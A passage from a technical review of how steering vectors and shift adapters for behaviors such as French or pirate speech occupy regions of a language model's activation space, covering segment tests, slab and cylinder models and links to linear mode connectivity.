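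Another experiment supports this explanation. In four models, Gröger and colleagues trained three adapters per behavior, each on a separate set of eight examples, and averaged the three. On traits, the average adapter kept 59% of the gain from full training, compared with 47% for a single adapter and 50% for a single adapter shrunk to the average's length. Averaging therefore seems to cancel what is particular to each set of examples. On the lookup table, where each adapter had stored different entries, averaging lowered the result from 10% to 7%.

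In the segment test, both lookup adapters are trained on every letter of the alphabet, so they should store the same table, though perhaps not in quite the same way. Lookup adapters can be split into one part that makes the model look something up and another that holds the entries. Combining the entries with a lookup part estimated from separately trained adapters produced the right entry 77% of the time, ranging from at least 99% in the Llama models to 34% in SmolLM2-1.7B. Imperfect compatibility of this kind may be why the maps have the deepest dips.

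Interventions trained from different seeds aren't always far apart. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that adapters from different seeds changed activations in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.98 in three models, whereas Wang and colleagues got low cosines between steering vectors from different seeds. A segment test between nearly parallel vectors would be easy to pass, so its result means little without the distance between the vectors.

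### Two sources of French

Adapters trained with different seeds still learn from the same teacher, the model under a system prompt. To vary the teacher, Gröger and colleagues trained a second kind of adapter whose target was the unmodified model's own answers, translated by a separate machine-translation model. They then tested the line from each of these adapters to one trained on prompted answers, for French, German and Spanish in 11 models, which gave 33 combinations of model and language.

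On each of the 33 lines, the lowest interior point kept at least 86% of the gain, with a median of 98% in French and German and 100% in Spanish. At every midpoint, more than 87% of the answers were in the target language. This is better evidence than the seed test that no line has a deep dip at the tested points, because the results include a minimum as well as a median. The adapters at the ends of the lines produced the target language in at least 88% of answers in every run, so no line started from an adapter that had failed to learn.

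Some of the pairs were not close neighbors when the researchers ranked each model's trained states by how similarly they change its activations. For French, the translation-trained state was the prompt-trained state's nearest neighbor in 6 of the 11 models and ranked between 2nd and 18th in another four. In Qwen2.5-0.5B it ranked 249th, but scores along the line between the two states stayed high there too.

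The two sources aren't completely independent. The translations began as the same model's answers, and both adapters started at zero and went through the same kind of training. The test shows that the connection doesn't depend on learning from answers the model itself wrote in the target language.

### A line between two behaviors

The study also graphs how well points on the lines between adapters for two different behaviors produce the first behavior. According to the caption, the pairs are those that "pass the identity call". Gröger and colleagues don't define this phrase or give numbers for the graph. The phrase may refer to the ranking of trained states by similarity. A state would then pass if its nearest neighbors were states for the same behavior, so that its behavior could be identified from its position, and the filter would exclude pairs that the ranking doesn't separate. This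 is a guess, and without a definition the graph is weak evidence.

Even with one, a decline in score along these lines would be unsurprising. An adapter for pirate speech doesn't make a model answer in French, so the French score has to fall somewhere on the way to it. Scoring both behaviors together would be more useful. On a line from French to German, for example, one could count answers in either language. Both ends would score high, and the middle would dip if the model went back to English or produced nonsense. This would show whether the segment test can detect a gap between two working adapters.

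### What the controls leave open

The control in the published test, a line from a trained state to a random vector of the same length, doesn't show this. The lowest interior point on such lines kept 0% of the gain for the rule behaviors, and none of the random lines in the two-source test stayed connected. These results show that not every large push produces the behavior. But because the random vector itself doesn't produce the behavior, the score must fall before the line reaches it, whether the region is connected or in several pieces.

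A fairer control would replace the second trained state, b, with a random vector at the same angle to a, and would compare the midpoints instead of the lowest scores. In Gemma, a random vector 24 degrees from a would probably work nearly as well as b, which would show how easy the test was. In Tulu, the random vector would fail, and the difference between the two midpoints would measure how much b contributes beyond its angle to a.

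Five points can also miss a narrow dip. If three of them lie inside the line, neighboring points are a quarter of its length apart. In Tulu, that is about a third of the length of a trained vector, which leaves room for a dip. Adherence is an average, normally over 1,000 held-out answers, so a narrow dip would show up only if it affected many prompts at the same place. Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps for one prompt at a time, and jumps at different places would mostly average out. But if every prompt failed on a different 1% of the line, the average would stay near 99% throughout. The region defined by the average score would then be connected, although no single prompt would work along the whole line.

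The most serious limitation is how the researchers found the endpoints. They used gradient descent, which changes the vectors step by step in whatever direction reduces the error, and every tested run began at zero. Suppose again that activations are single numbers and the model answers in French above 3 and below −3. If the error falls faster going up from zero than going down, every run will end above 3. Every point on a line between two endpoints will then produce French, and the researchers will miss the region below −3. The lines therefore show that the vectors this training finds are connected, but not that all working vectors are.

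The two-source test partly addresses this last problem, because it changes the training text but not the starting point or the method. It doesn't help with the other problems, because it uses the same random control and nothing suggests that it samples the lines more finely.

A stronger test would look for working vectors by other methods, and Gröger and colleagues already have one that needs no training. They placed four worked examples in a prompt and averaged the resulting change in activation over many questions, which gives one vector per layer. These vectors are almost exactly perpendicular to the shift adapters, with median cosines between 0.00 and 0.03 at every depth for the traits and transformations. Some still work fairly well on their own. In Qwen3.5-9B, the examples raise the average score on the transformations by 0.65, and the vector alone produces 74% of that gain. The line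 from such a vector to a trained adapter would be a much harder test than the line between adapters trained from two seeds, but they report no score for it.

They also trained some adapters that started from example vectors instead of zero. In OLMo-2-7B, after 105 billion tokens of pretraining, these adapters could produce 24 to 33 of 42 writing systems, compared with 38 to 41 for adapters that started at zero. Researchers could run the segment test on pairs of adapters that both produce the same writing system. They could also start adapters from large random vectors, or penalize each new adapter for resembling earlier ones, and keep only those that still score well. They could then test extra points around the lowest score on each line and report the worst line as well as the median.

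## How wide is the region, and in which directions?

A line between two trained states is more likely to stay inside a wide region than a narrow one. To measure the width, Gröger and colleagues started from one trained state and moved away from it, by changing the vector's length and by turning it toward another direction. If a is the trained state and r is a vector of the same length at right angles to it, every vector they tested has the form

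v = α(a cos θ + r sin θ),

where α is the strength (1 is the trained strength) and θ is the angle between v and a. They scored 7 strengths and 9 angles for each behavior on all 18 models, with r chosen at random. The table shows how far the vector can typically go before it loses a tenth or half of the trained gain. The last row covers 12 kinds of instruction from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program checks whether the answer complies.

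| Behaviors | Strengths that keep 90% | Strengths that keep half | Angle that keeps 90% | Angle that keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four traits | 0.83 to 1.25 | 0.70 to 1.66 | 31.4° | 44.1° |
| Five rule behaviors | 0.70 to 1.40 | all tested, 0.5 to 2 | 42.6° | 58.1° |
| All nine together | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.61 to 1.86 | 34° | 50° |
| IFEval instructions | 0.92 to 1.05 | 0.59 to 1.27 | 16.4° | 58.7° |

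The limits on strength are fairly tight. A weak vector doesn't move the activations far enough. At twice the trained strength, the bullet-point vector keeps 58% of its best score and the French vector keeps 35%, while the pirate and grumpy critic vectors score below the unmodified model. At four times the trained strength, the average gain on traits disappears. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes two ways too much steering breaks a model: the probability concentrates on a few tokens, or the output stops depending on the prompt.

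An angle of 44° covers almost none of a high-dimensional space. In the 131,072 dimensions of a French adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions are almost exactly at right angles, and the chance that a random vector lies within 44° of a given state is less than one in 10^20,000. The region is therefore nearly impossible to find by picking directions at random, even though it is wide when measured from a vector already inside it.

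### One component sets most of the edge

Strength and angle limit the region mostly through α cos θ, the component of v along the trained direction, in units of the trained length. A single curve in α cos θ accounts for 62% of the variation in score within a typical run. The angle alone accounts for 26%, the distance from the trained state for 24% and the strength for 13%. On the traits, vectors keep at least half the gain when α cos θ is between 0.70 and 1.66.

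At the trained strength, the score halves at 44.1°, where α cos θ is 0.72. Under this rule, the edge should be at 0.72 at every strength, so a vector at 0.85 of the trained strength should reach it at 32°, and one at twice the trained strength at 69°. The measured angles are 33.9° and 70.0°, although the second comes only from runs whose score still falls below half at that strength. Turning a vector that is too strong can raise the trait score. At twice the trained strength, the average score is 0.140 without a turn and 0.248 after a turn of 45°, which lowers α cos θ from 2 to 1.41.

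Sideways movement affects the score much less. Inside the band, the score changes by at most 16% of its peak as the sideways component grows to twice the trained length. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a reason. It estimates that 86% to 94% of a random sideways push has no first-order effect on the output, and that the rest changes it in no consistent direction.

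### A slab model

The segment test in Tulu-3-8B-SFT doesn't fit a band around the trained direction. The two trained states have a cosine of 0.13, so if both have length 1, their midpoint has length √((1 + 0.13)/2) = 0.75 and a component of (1 + 0.13)/2 = 0.565 along either state. That component is below the band's edge at 0.70, yet the behavior persisted along the line between the two states.

The behavior therefore can't depend on the trained direction as such. A simple alternative, which is an inference from these figures and not a proposal by Gröger and colleagues, is that it needs only enough projection on one hidden direction u, of length 1, which no single run finds exactly. The region is then a slab, the space between two parallel flat walls:

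S = { v : c₁ ≤ u · v ≤ c₂ }.

Write the two trained states as a = ku + e and b = ku + f. Both have the same projection k on u, while e and f are leftovers from the two runs, at right angles to u. Training has little reason to remove leftovers that don't affect the score. If they are unrelated, they will be nearly at right angles to each other in a space this large, so

a · b = k² + e · f ≈ k².

A cosine of 0.13 then means that k is 0.36, and most of each vector is leftover. In Gemma-2-2B, where the cosine is 0.91, k is 0.95. On the line between the two states,

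u · [(1 − t)a + tb] = (1 − t)k + tk = k

for every t, so the score stays flat however far apart they are. And when a state turns toward a random direction r,

u · v = α(k cos θ + (u · r) sin θ) ≈ kα cos θ,

because u · r is typically only about 0.003 in 131,072 dimensions. The score therefore depends on α cos θ, and the measured band puts the walls at 0.70k and 1.66k.

The single assumption that the region is a slab accounts for the low cosine, the flat line and the fall-off with α cos θ. A slab is convex, so the region would also be connected. But nobody has measured u, and other shapes could produce the same three results.

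### Where the slab model fails

Besides random directions, which are the easy case, Gröger and colleagues turned trained states toward the states of other behaviors and toward random combinations of other traits' states. They first removed any part of the new direction that lay along the trained one, so the angles are comparable.

| Turned toward | Traits, 90% kept | Traits, half kept | Rules, 90% kept | Rules, half kept |
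|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random direction | 31.3° | 43.9° | 42.6° | 58.1° |
| A combination of other traits' states | 23.8° | 38.6° | – | – |
| Another behavior's state | 12.9° | 25.6° | 22.0° | 36.0° |

At 25.6°, α cos θ is still 0.90, well inside the band, but half the gain is lost. A sideways step of 0.43 trained lengths toward another trait reduces the gain more than a step of two lengths in a random direction. Scoring may explain part of this, because a French answer in the voice of a pirate shares fewer words with the reference answer. It can't explain all of it, because bullet points also lose their score sooner in this direction, and they are scored by a format check that ignores wording.

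A single slab could fit these angles only if the other traits' vectors pointed partly against u. It seems more natural to assume that the region has additional boundaries in the directions associated with other behaviors. In most random directions, these boundaries would be too far away to notice.

A pure slab would fill any flat plane through several trained states, because every point on such a plane has the same projection k. Gröger and colleagues tested this by mapping planes for five behaviors on all 18 models, with each plane based on four independently trained states. Four points rarely lie on one plane, so some states can only be close to it. Each point on a map is a shift adapter that they added to the model and scored on generated text. For bullet points and one-word answers, the score stays above half its peak across the whole map, as it would in a slab. For French, pirate and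 an excited-child persona, the high-scoring regions are bounded islands. Small differences in k between runs can't explain these islands, because they would only cut the plane along straight edges.

The apparent failure of the model for personas and languages may come from the scoring, because the split between behaviors exactly matches the split between scoring methods. The two behaviors that fill the frame are scored with a format check, which an answer can pass in any wording, while the three that form islands are scored by word overlap, which drops as soon as the wording changes. Scoring the French planes with a language identifier would show whether the island marks the limits of French or only of one way of phrasing the answers.

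Maps such as the lookup table also don't fit well, because the stored entries need their own space and the score dips along lines between separately trained maps. A result from the adapters trained on eight examples each is also hard to explain. Shrinking a single adapter to the length of the average of three should have lowered its projection on u, and so its score, but the score rose slightly. The leftover components in those adapters may do some harm, or the adapters may have been slightly too strong.

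It is harder to tell whether vectors found in other ways lie in the same slab. The vectors built from worked examples have cosines of at most about 0.03 with trained adapters. If two adapters have a cosine of 0.13 with each other, an example vector would have to be at least about three times as long as an adapter (0.70 × 0.13/0.03) to reach the near wall. If the adapters had a higher cosine with each other, it would have to be longer still. An example vector that produces the behavior at a shorter length would be outside the slab, either in a separate piece of the region or in part of a region with a more complicated shape.

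The simplest direct test would be to average adapters from many seeds. In Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the average of ten should have a length of about 0.47, because the parts that differ between seeds cancel, and it should keep nearly all of the gain. If it does, its direction is a good estimate of u, which researchers could use to predict the scores of new vectors.

### Area, adherence and training

Gröger and colleagues also measured each region's area as the share of the grid of strengths and angles where a vector keeps at least half its gain. Stronger behaviors tend to have larger regions. The within-model rank correlation between area and the trained state's score averages 0.64 and is positive in all 18 models, ranging from 0.13 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.87 in Llama-3.2-3B.

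Some of this correlation probably comes, again, from how the behaviors are scored. French, pirate and grumpy critic have the narrowest regions and the lowest scores, and they are the only three of the nine behaviors scored by word overlap. A check that gives full marks to any correct answer can miss small losses of control, and missing them would raise both the score and the area.

A random search that didn't use the trained adapters provides some evidence that area measures something about the model itself. The researchers added random noise to all of a model's weights, 300 times at each noise level, and retested the best 20 noisy models on new prompts. They counted the search as successful if a noisy model still wrote fluently and beat the unmodified model by at least 0.10. It succeeded for none of the behaviors in the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17% in the widest quarter. But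 a gain of 0.10 is far below half the trained gain for behaviors such as copying, so the noisy models may not have reached the region.

The change during training is harder to attribute to scoring, because the behaviors are the same at every stage. Gröger and colleagues scored a 7 × 7 grid on the plane through three trained states, for 10 behaviors at 6 stages of OLMo-2-7B. The table gives the share of the plane where the score is at least half its peak.

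| Stage of OLMo-2-7B | Area |
|---|---|
| 449 billion tokens | 0.13 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 0.17 |
| Released base model | 0.40 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 |
| After preference tuning | 0.80 |
| Final instruct model | 0.79 |

Most of the growth comes late, and supervised fine-tuning on example answers nearly doubles the area. Across the 60 planes, those with a larger area also tend to have a higher maximum score (rank correlation 0.84). However, the area is measured as a share of the frame, so it depends on the frame's size. If that size follows the spacing of the three states, the share could rise because the states move closer together, even if the region's absolute width stays the same.

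The early planes also give little evidence about connectivity. An area of 0.13 is about 6 of the 49 grid points, too few to show whether the three states share one island. A segment test on these checkpoints would be useful because a region could begin as separate pieces that join as the model learns.

### The edge of an activation plateau

The slab model's extra walls raise the question of how a region's limits in different directions combine. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured this for activation plateaus, so their results concern output regions. They rotated an activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B toward a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau breaks at the smallest angle where this movement passes a threshold.

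They then took directions in pairs and turned activations toward mixtures of the two. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the breaking angles for directions d₁ and d₂ alone, and θ(φ) the breaking angle for the mixture d₁ cos φ + d₂ sin φ. (The method first makes the two directions perpendicular to each other and to the activation.) The measured angles closely fit a curve called a superellipse:

(sin θ(φ) cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ(φ) sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1.

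With p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each direction. With p above 2, the curve bulges outward, and a mixture has to go further to break the plateau. As p grows without limit, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has its own threshold, unaffected by movement in the other direction. If both pure directions break the plateau at 20°, an equal mixture breaks it at 20° for p = 2, at 21.0° for p = 2.3, at 22.6° for p = 3 and at 28.9° in the limit.

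A theory of how models store more features than they have dimensions gives a reason to expect p above 2. The feature directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature produces a little false signal along many others. To compute with these features, a model has to suppress the small mixed signals while still responding to a real feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. An ellipse can't provide it, because p = 2 makes the response a quadratic form. A quadratic form has only as many independent sensitivities as the space has dimensions, so it can't respond more strongly to each of a larger number of features than to all their mixtures.

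The researchers fitted p for three kinds of direction that might be features. Contrastive directions are built from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", as steering vectors usually are. The second kind comes from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and the third from MELBO, which searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. They compared these with three controls, including principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most.

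| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

The random differences are the most useful control. Each is an average of 30 differences between activations from randomly paired texts, so it is built the same way as a contrastive direction except that the pairs share no concept. Unlike purely random directions, these directions follow the natural variation of activations. Their p is about 2, so averaging differences between real activations is not enough to produce the bulge.

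As the researchers turned contrastive directions toward random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a small network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true features and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. The true features of a language model could therefore have a higher p than the table suggests. But a high p isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary searches, directions with a high p often didn't otherwise behave like features.

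The contrastive result holds in six models and under every change of setup tested, but the bulge is slight. At p = 2.3, if a pure direction breaks the plateau at 20°, an equal mixture breaks it at about 21°. Each fit uses the median response of 30 activations, so it describes a typical plateau and could miss irregularities in individual ones.

The behavior measurements show a similar pattern. Turning a trait 25.6° toward one other trait halves its gain, but it takes a 38.6° turn toward a random combination of other traits to do the same. This comparison is loose because a random combination can subtract traits as well as add them. If the same geometry applied to intervention regions, the extra walls would not be independent, because p is much closer to its value for an ellipse than to its value for a square. Small pushes toward several other behaviors would then add up, so a vector could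 leave the region without moving far toward any one of them.

### A cylinder instead of a slab

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a cylinder in which sideways movement matters more. Each prompt has its own cylinder, whose axis runs from the activation on the plain prompt to the activation on the same prompt with an instruction to express some concept, such as C++ syntax. A steering vector has a part along this axis and a part across it. The direction of the part across the axis, which they call the vector's phase, can make the concept appear sooner, delay it or suppress it. The favorable phases form "sensitive sectors" around the axis.

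The argument starts from the same shortage of dimensions. The axis is a sum of contributions from many overlapping concepts, so their components perpendicular to the axis must cancel. A perpendicular push upsets this balance, favoring the target concept in some directions and opposing it in others. Different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis, so the axis alone doesn't determine which directions favor the target.

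To look for the cylinder, Gao and colleagues trained 20 steering vectors for each prompt, with length limits from 0.1 to 2 times the length of the axis. They took the vectors' first principal component as the cylinder's axis and the next two as the plane across it. In Gemma-2B-IT, these three components explained 95% of the variance over 2,451 cylinders. This result is weaker support for a cylinder than it seems, because each vector started as a scaled copy of the same difference, which already stretched the set along one direction, and a smooth path of 20 points rarely needs many components.

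They then measured the loss, which is low when the model gives the target answer, at points all over each cylinder. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 around it. In a control with random directions, the figures were 1.59 and 0.07. Phase, the position around the axis, therefore has an effect, but it is about a twelfth as large as that of moving along the axis. Random directions are a weak control because most of them do little, so differences between randomly paired activations would be a better comparison here too.

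In another test, Gao and colleagues shrank only the sideways part of ordinary steering vectors for 100 concepts. Both the concept and garbled output then appeared only at higher steering strengths. But shrinking part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, which would raise the strength needed for both effects whatever the region's shape. Separating the two explanations would require restoring the vectors' original length.

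They also fitted a formula in which steerability, the rise in success rate per unit of vector length, is proportional to sin^m θ cos^n θ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the axis, and m and n are positive. Taken literally, the formula gives zero steerability to a vector exactly along the axis, although the paper elsewhere treats that direction as ideal.

Prompts with similar axes didn't tend to need similar steering strengths before the concept appeared (the correlation was −0.034). A noisy measure of the required strength could hide a relationship, but the result fits the claim that the axis leaves out something important. Variation in the axis also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences for individual training examples point in similar directions.

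The slab and the cylinder may both be accurate, because they describe different scores. Gröger and colleagues average over hundreds of prompts, while Gao and colleagues examine one at a time. If a sideways push helps some prompts and hurts others, the average can stay nearly flat, and the region will look like a slab even though it isn't one for any single prompt. Scoring each prompt separately as a shift adapter moves sideways would show whether the average hides sectors that help or hurt individual prompts.

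## What does linear mode connectivity between weights add?

The segment test, like the barrier, comes from work on a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trained network is a point in weight space, which has one coordinate per weight, and averaging two networks weight by weight gives the point halfway between them. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if the loss stays roughly level along the straight line between them, which means the barrier is close to zero. A "mode" is a point where training ends. A shift adapter is also a set of trained weights, so this older work helps us judge how surprising a flat line between two adapters is.

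Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used the test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to measure how much the random choices in training matter. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the data in a different random order. They then measured the error at 30 points on the line between the copies' weights. They counted the copies as connected if the highest error was less than 2 percentage points above the two copies' mean error.

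When the copies split before any training, only the smallest network's copies connected. For the other networks, error along the straight line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. Copies did connect if they shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two networks with a full training run after every split, and the results hardly changed.

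### Reordered neurons

Networks with different starting points can fail the test even if they compute exactly the same function, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Take a network with two neurons,

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x),

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights (1, −1), it computes the absolute value of x. With weights (−1, 1), it does the same, but the neurons have swapped roles. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, and the output is 0 for every x. Swapping the second network's neurons makes the two networks identical, and the barrier disappears.

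*Permutation matching* looks for such a reordering. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions, both from a method called Git Re-Basin. One reorders network B's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to network A's, and the other does the same for activations on shared inputs. Permutation matching connected independently trained ResNets, but only after researchers made the networks 32 times wider.

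Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be changed in more ways than this without changing their output. Li and Shen (2026) list several in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For example, one can rotate the whole residual stream, as long as every layer that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match. The table gives the loss barrier on Wikipedia text between independently trained Pythia models of the same size.

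| Alignment | 14M | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Weight matching ignores the loss and does little to lower the barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) introduced learned matching, which adjusts one model's transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss along the line. Li and Shen's dual version adjusts both models. Neither method changes what the two endpoint models compute, so most of the original barrier came from mismatched coordinates. The barrier stayed low for Pythia-6.9B but was much higher for OLMo-7B. The search may have missed a good alignment for OLMo-7B, or the two OLMo models may really differ.

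### Models with the same base

Fine-tuned models often don't need their neurons matched, because they inherit the neuron order of a common base model. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, checked this in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that instruction tuning had moved the feed-forward weights slightly and kept the neurons in place. The weights before and after tuning had a cosine similarity of about 1.000. Shuffling the layer's 8,960 neurons left its function unchanged but lowered the similarity to 0.002.

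Wang also measured the loss on Wikipedia text along the line from each instruct model's weights to its base model's weights. The loss fell steadily for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so there was no barrier. It rose by about 2.7 nats for Llama-3.2-1B. Each added nat multiplies perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, by a factor of e. The loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8 nats for coding and math models built from Qwen2.5-1.5B by long further pretraining.

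Some of the larger rises may not be barriers, because Wang measured them from the fine-tuned model's loss instead of the mean loss of the two endpoints. A base model seems unlikely to predict Wikipedia text 7 nats worse than its own coding version. The test interpolated the models' layers, and if it left the input and output embeddings unchanged, the line ended at a hybrid of the two models instead of the base. Still, the coding and math weights had moved far from the base, with cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.75, so a shared starting point may not be enough to keep models linearly connected after heavy training.

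Earlier work on smaller language models is consistent with the four flat lines. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) fine-tuned two copies of T5 on the same data in different orders and found that they connected well. Some points on the line between them scored higher than either copy. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains such results this way: because fine-tuning updates are small, they usually leave a model in the same low-loss area as its base.

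### Averaging weights and averaging features

Zhou and colleagues asked what happens inside a network halfway along a flat line. Let f^(ℓ)(θ) be the features, meaning the activations at layer ℓ, of a network with weights θ. They found that connected networks A and B satisfy

c · f^(ℓ)(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ α f^(ℓ)(θ_A) + (1 − α) f^(ℓ)(θ_B)

at nearly every layer and for every α from 0 to 1, where c is a positive number, usually close to 1. Averaging the weights gives nearly the same features as averaging the features themselves. They call this *layerwise linear feature connectivity*.

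They also prove that two conditions are enough to produce it in a ReLU network. Let W_A and W_B be the two networks' weight matrices at one layer, and H_A and H_B the features that enter it. The first condition, commutativity, is that swapping the inputs leaves the sum unchanged:

W_A H_A + W_B H_B = W_A H_B + W_B H_A.

If the features have averaged correctly up to this layer, the halfway network computes

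½(W_A + W_B) · ½(H_A + H_B) = ¼(W_A H_A + W_B H_B + W_A H_B + W_B H_A) = ½(W_A H_A + W_B H_B),

which is the average of what A and B compute. The features then pass through the ReLU, so the other condition is that the ReLU of an average equals the average of the ReLUs. This holds for any neuron that is on in both networks or off in both. Both networks receive the same input, so the argument can start at the bottom layer and continue upward.

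The evidence comes from image classifiers of several types. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the features of the interpolated network pointed in almost the same direction as the interpolated features. The features of A and B differed clearly, so the result can't be explained by the two networks having nearly identical features. Pairs of independently trained networks without matching did not show this agreement. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) later reported a similar result for models fine-tuned from one checkpoint on different tasks.

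### Same accuracy, different mechanisms

Models with a shared base and equally good scores aren't always connected by a flat line. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined copies of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer. They fell into two clusters, with flat lines within each cluster and barriers between the clusters.

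The researchers then gave the models pairs of sentences with the same words but different meanings. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog" as equivalent, because they relied on which words appeared rather than on their order. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to syntax. In a similar experiment on matching questions, models near the center of a cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, so more training would probably not have merged the two clusters.

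Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) created such a difference on purpose in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to each training image, whose position indicated the correct label. A network trained on these images learned to use the box's position, while one trained on images without the box learned to recognize the object. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. Moving the box at random sharply reduced the first network's accuracy but didn't change the second's, so the two networks were mechanistically dissimilar.

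Both networks did well on images with the box, but the straight line between them had a barrier, even after permutation matching. Curved paths connected them. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models can't be linearly connected after accounting for symmetries such as neuron order, they use different mechanisms. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer.

The conjecture doesn't imply its converse, so a flat line doesn't prove that two models share a mechanism. In linear regression, for example, the average of any two exact solutions is also an exact solution, even if the two rely on different inputs. A flat line is still some evidence of a shared mechanism, because a shared mechanism should produce one.

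Fine-tuning often left the mechanism intact. In one test, 60% of the original training images had the box, and the researchers then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without it. The network reached 75.7% accuracy on images without the box. But when they replaced the object and kept the box, it still gave the box's label 83.4% of the time. Another method pushed the network across a loss barrier and penalized differences between its features with and without the box. This lowered the rate to 8.75%, close to chance for ten labels.

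### A shift adapter as a set of weights

None of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues studied has a trained constant at the output of a layer, so a shift adapter adds new weights, which are all zero in the unmodified model. A line between two French adapters for Llama-3.1-8B changes only these weights and leaves about 8 billion others fixed. This line is also a path of displacements in activation space, so the segment test is a test of linear mode connectivity in a small part of weight space, with a behavior score in place of the loss. If the score stays flat along the line, that result also holds in the full weight space. A barrier would be less conclusive, because a path that also changes other weights might avoid it.

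Reordering an adapter's numbers within one fixed model gives a different intervention, because the frozen layers use each coordinate of the residual stream in a specific way. Neuron order therefore couldn't explain a barrier between two adapters for the same behavior. Adapters still have some redundancy between layers. A vector added at layer 10 remains in the stream at layer 11, so part of it could be moved from one layer's vector to the next without changing much. This might help explain why adapters can have low cosine similarity and still connect, but it would produce a continuous range of equivalent adapters rather than the separate copies that permutation produces.

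Zhou and colleagues' conditions also become simpler. Two adapters use the same frozen matrices, so W_A = W_B and commutativity holds automatically. The remaining condition is that the nonlinear parts of the model behave almost linearly between the two adapted states. Their proof covers ReLU networks but not attention, so this is only a plausible extension. One could test it by comparing the halfway adapter's activations at each layer with the average of the two adapters' activations.

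Even perfect averaging wouldn't guarantee that the behavior survives. Suppose the model under two French adapters gives these scores to the first word of an answer:

| Adapter | "Oui" | "The" | "Il" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

Both adapters start the answer in French, but their average starts it in English. This problem doesn't arise with image classifiers because each image has only one correct label, and if both networks rank it first, so does their average. When a behavior has many acceptable outputs, the two networks can rank different acceptable outputs first, and their average can then rank an unacceptable one first. Linear features therefore don't guarantee the flat lines between French adapters, which are a finding about the scores.

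The BERT clusters suggest that Gröger and colleagues could have missed a separate region, because they trained only three seeds per behavior. If a fifth of all runs ended in a separate region, three runs would all land in the same region about half the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52). Two random runs would land in different regions 32% of the time, which is too rare to affect a median. However, the average barriers make such a common split unlikely. If the trait score fell from a typical 0.4 to zero on 32% of lines, the average drop would be 0.13, but the largest average in any model was 0.019. An average of 0.019 would still allow about one line in 20 to fail completely.

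One could test whether two French adapters share a mechanism by changing the input, as Lubana and colleagues did. For example, the questions could be in Spanish or ask for a translation into German. If one adapter still produced French and the other didn't, their mechanisms would differ, even if the adapters were linearly connected on ordinary questions.

### Neural thickets

Random changes to all of a model's weights provide another link between weight space and intervention regions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise ε to the weights θ of Qwen2.5 models and measured how often a task score s improved by at least m:

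δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

This *solution density* rose with model size across models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the improved models were specialists, better at one task and worse at others. Gan and Isola call such a neighborhood a thicket. Combining the answers of the best 50 noisy models by vote mostly matched or beat standard training methods, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting.

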